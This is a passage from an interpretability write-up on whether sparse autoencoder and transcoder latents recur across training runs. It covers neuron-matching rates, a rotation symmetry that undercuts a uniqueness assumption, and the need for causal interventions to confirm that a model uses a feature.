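The widest transcoder had roughly 30 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about twice as many recurring ones. Latents that never activate can't fully explain this, because the recurring latents also made up a falling share of activations as the transcoders got wider. In the widest transcoder, more than half of the recurring latents didn't match a neuron, so the counts don't quite support Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that only latents matching neurons recur. Latents that matched a neuron were still far more likely to recur; about 91% did, compared with about 1% of the rest.

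More training or data can make two runs agree only if there is a single best dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues explicitly assume this in their proof that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually learn the same latents. The assumption fails in the earlier time-of-year example, where eight latents are spaced evenly around a circle. If activations are also spread evenly around the circle, rotating all eight latents by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged. Two runs could therefore learn different rotations, and no amount of data would make one better than the other.

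In that case, the SAEs learn different individual latents that lie in the same plane. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that this is common, and that the latents that differ between runs fall into the same small subspaces and contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. A researcher could then trust the subspace but shouldn't treat one of its latents as a variable the model uses.

Reproducible latents aren't necessarily right either. In the French and law example, training for sparsity favours the three combined latents, so they could appear in every run. To show that the model uses French and law separately, a researcher would have to change one of them inside the model and check that the model's predictions changed as expected.
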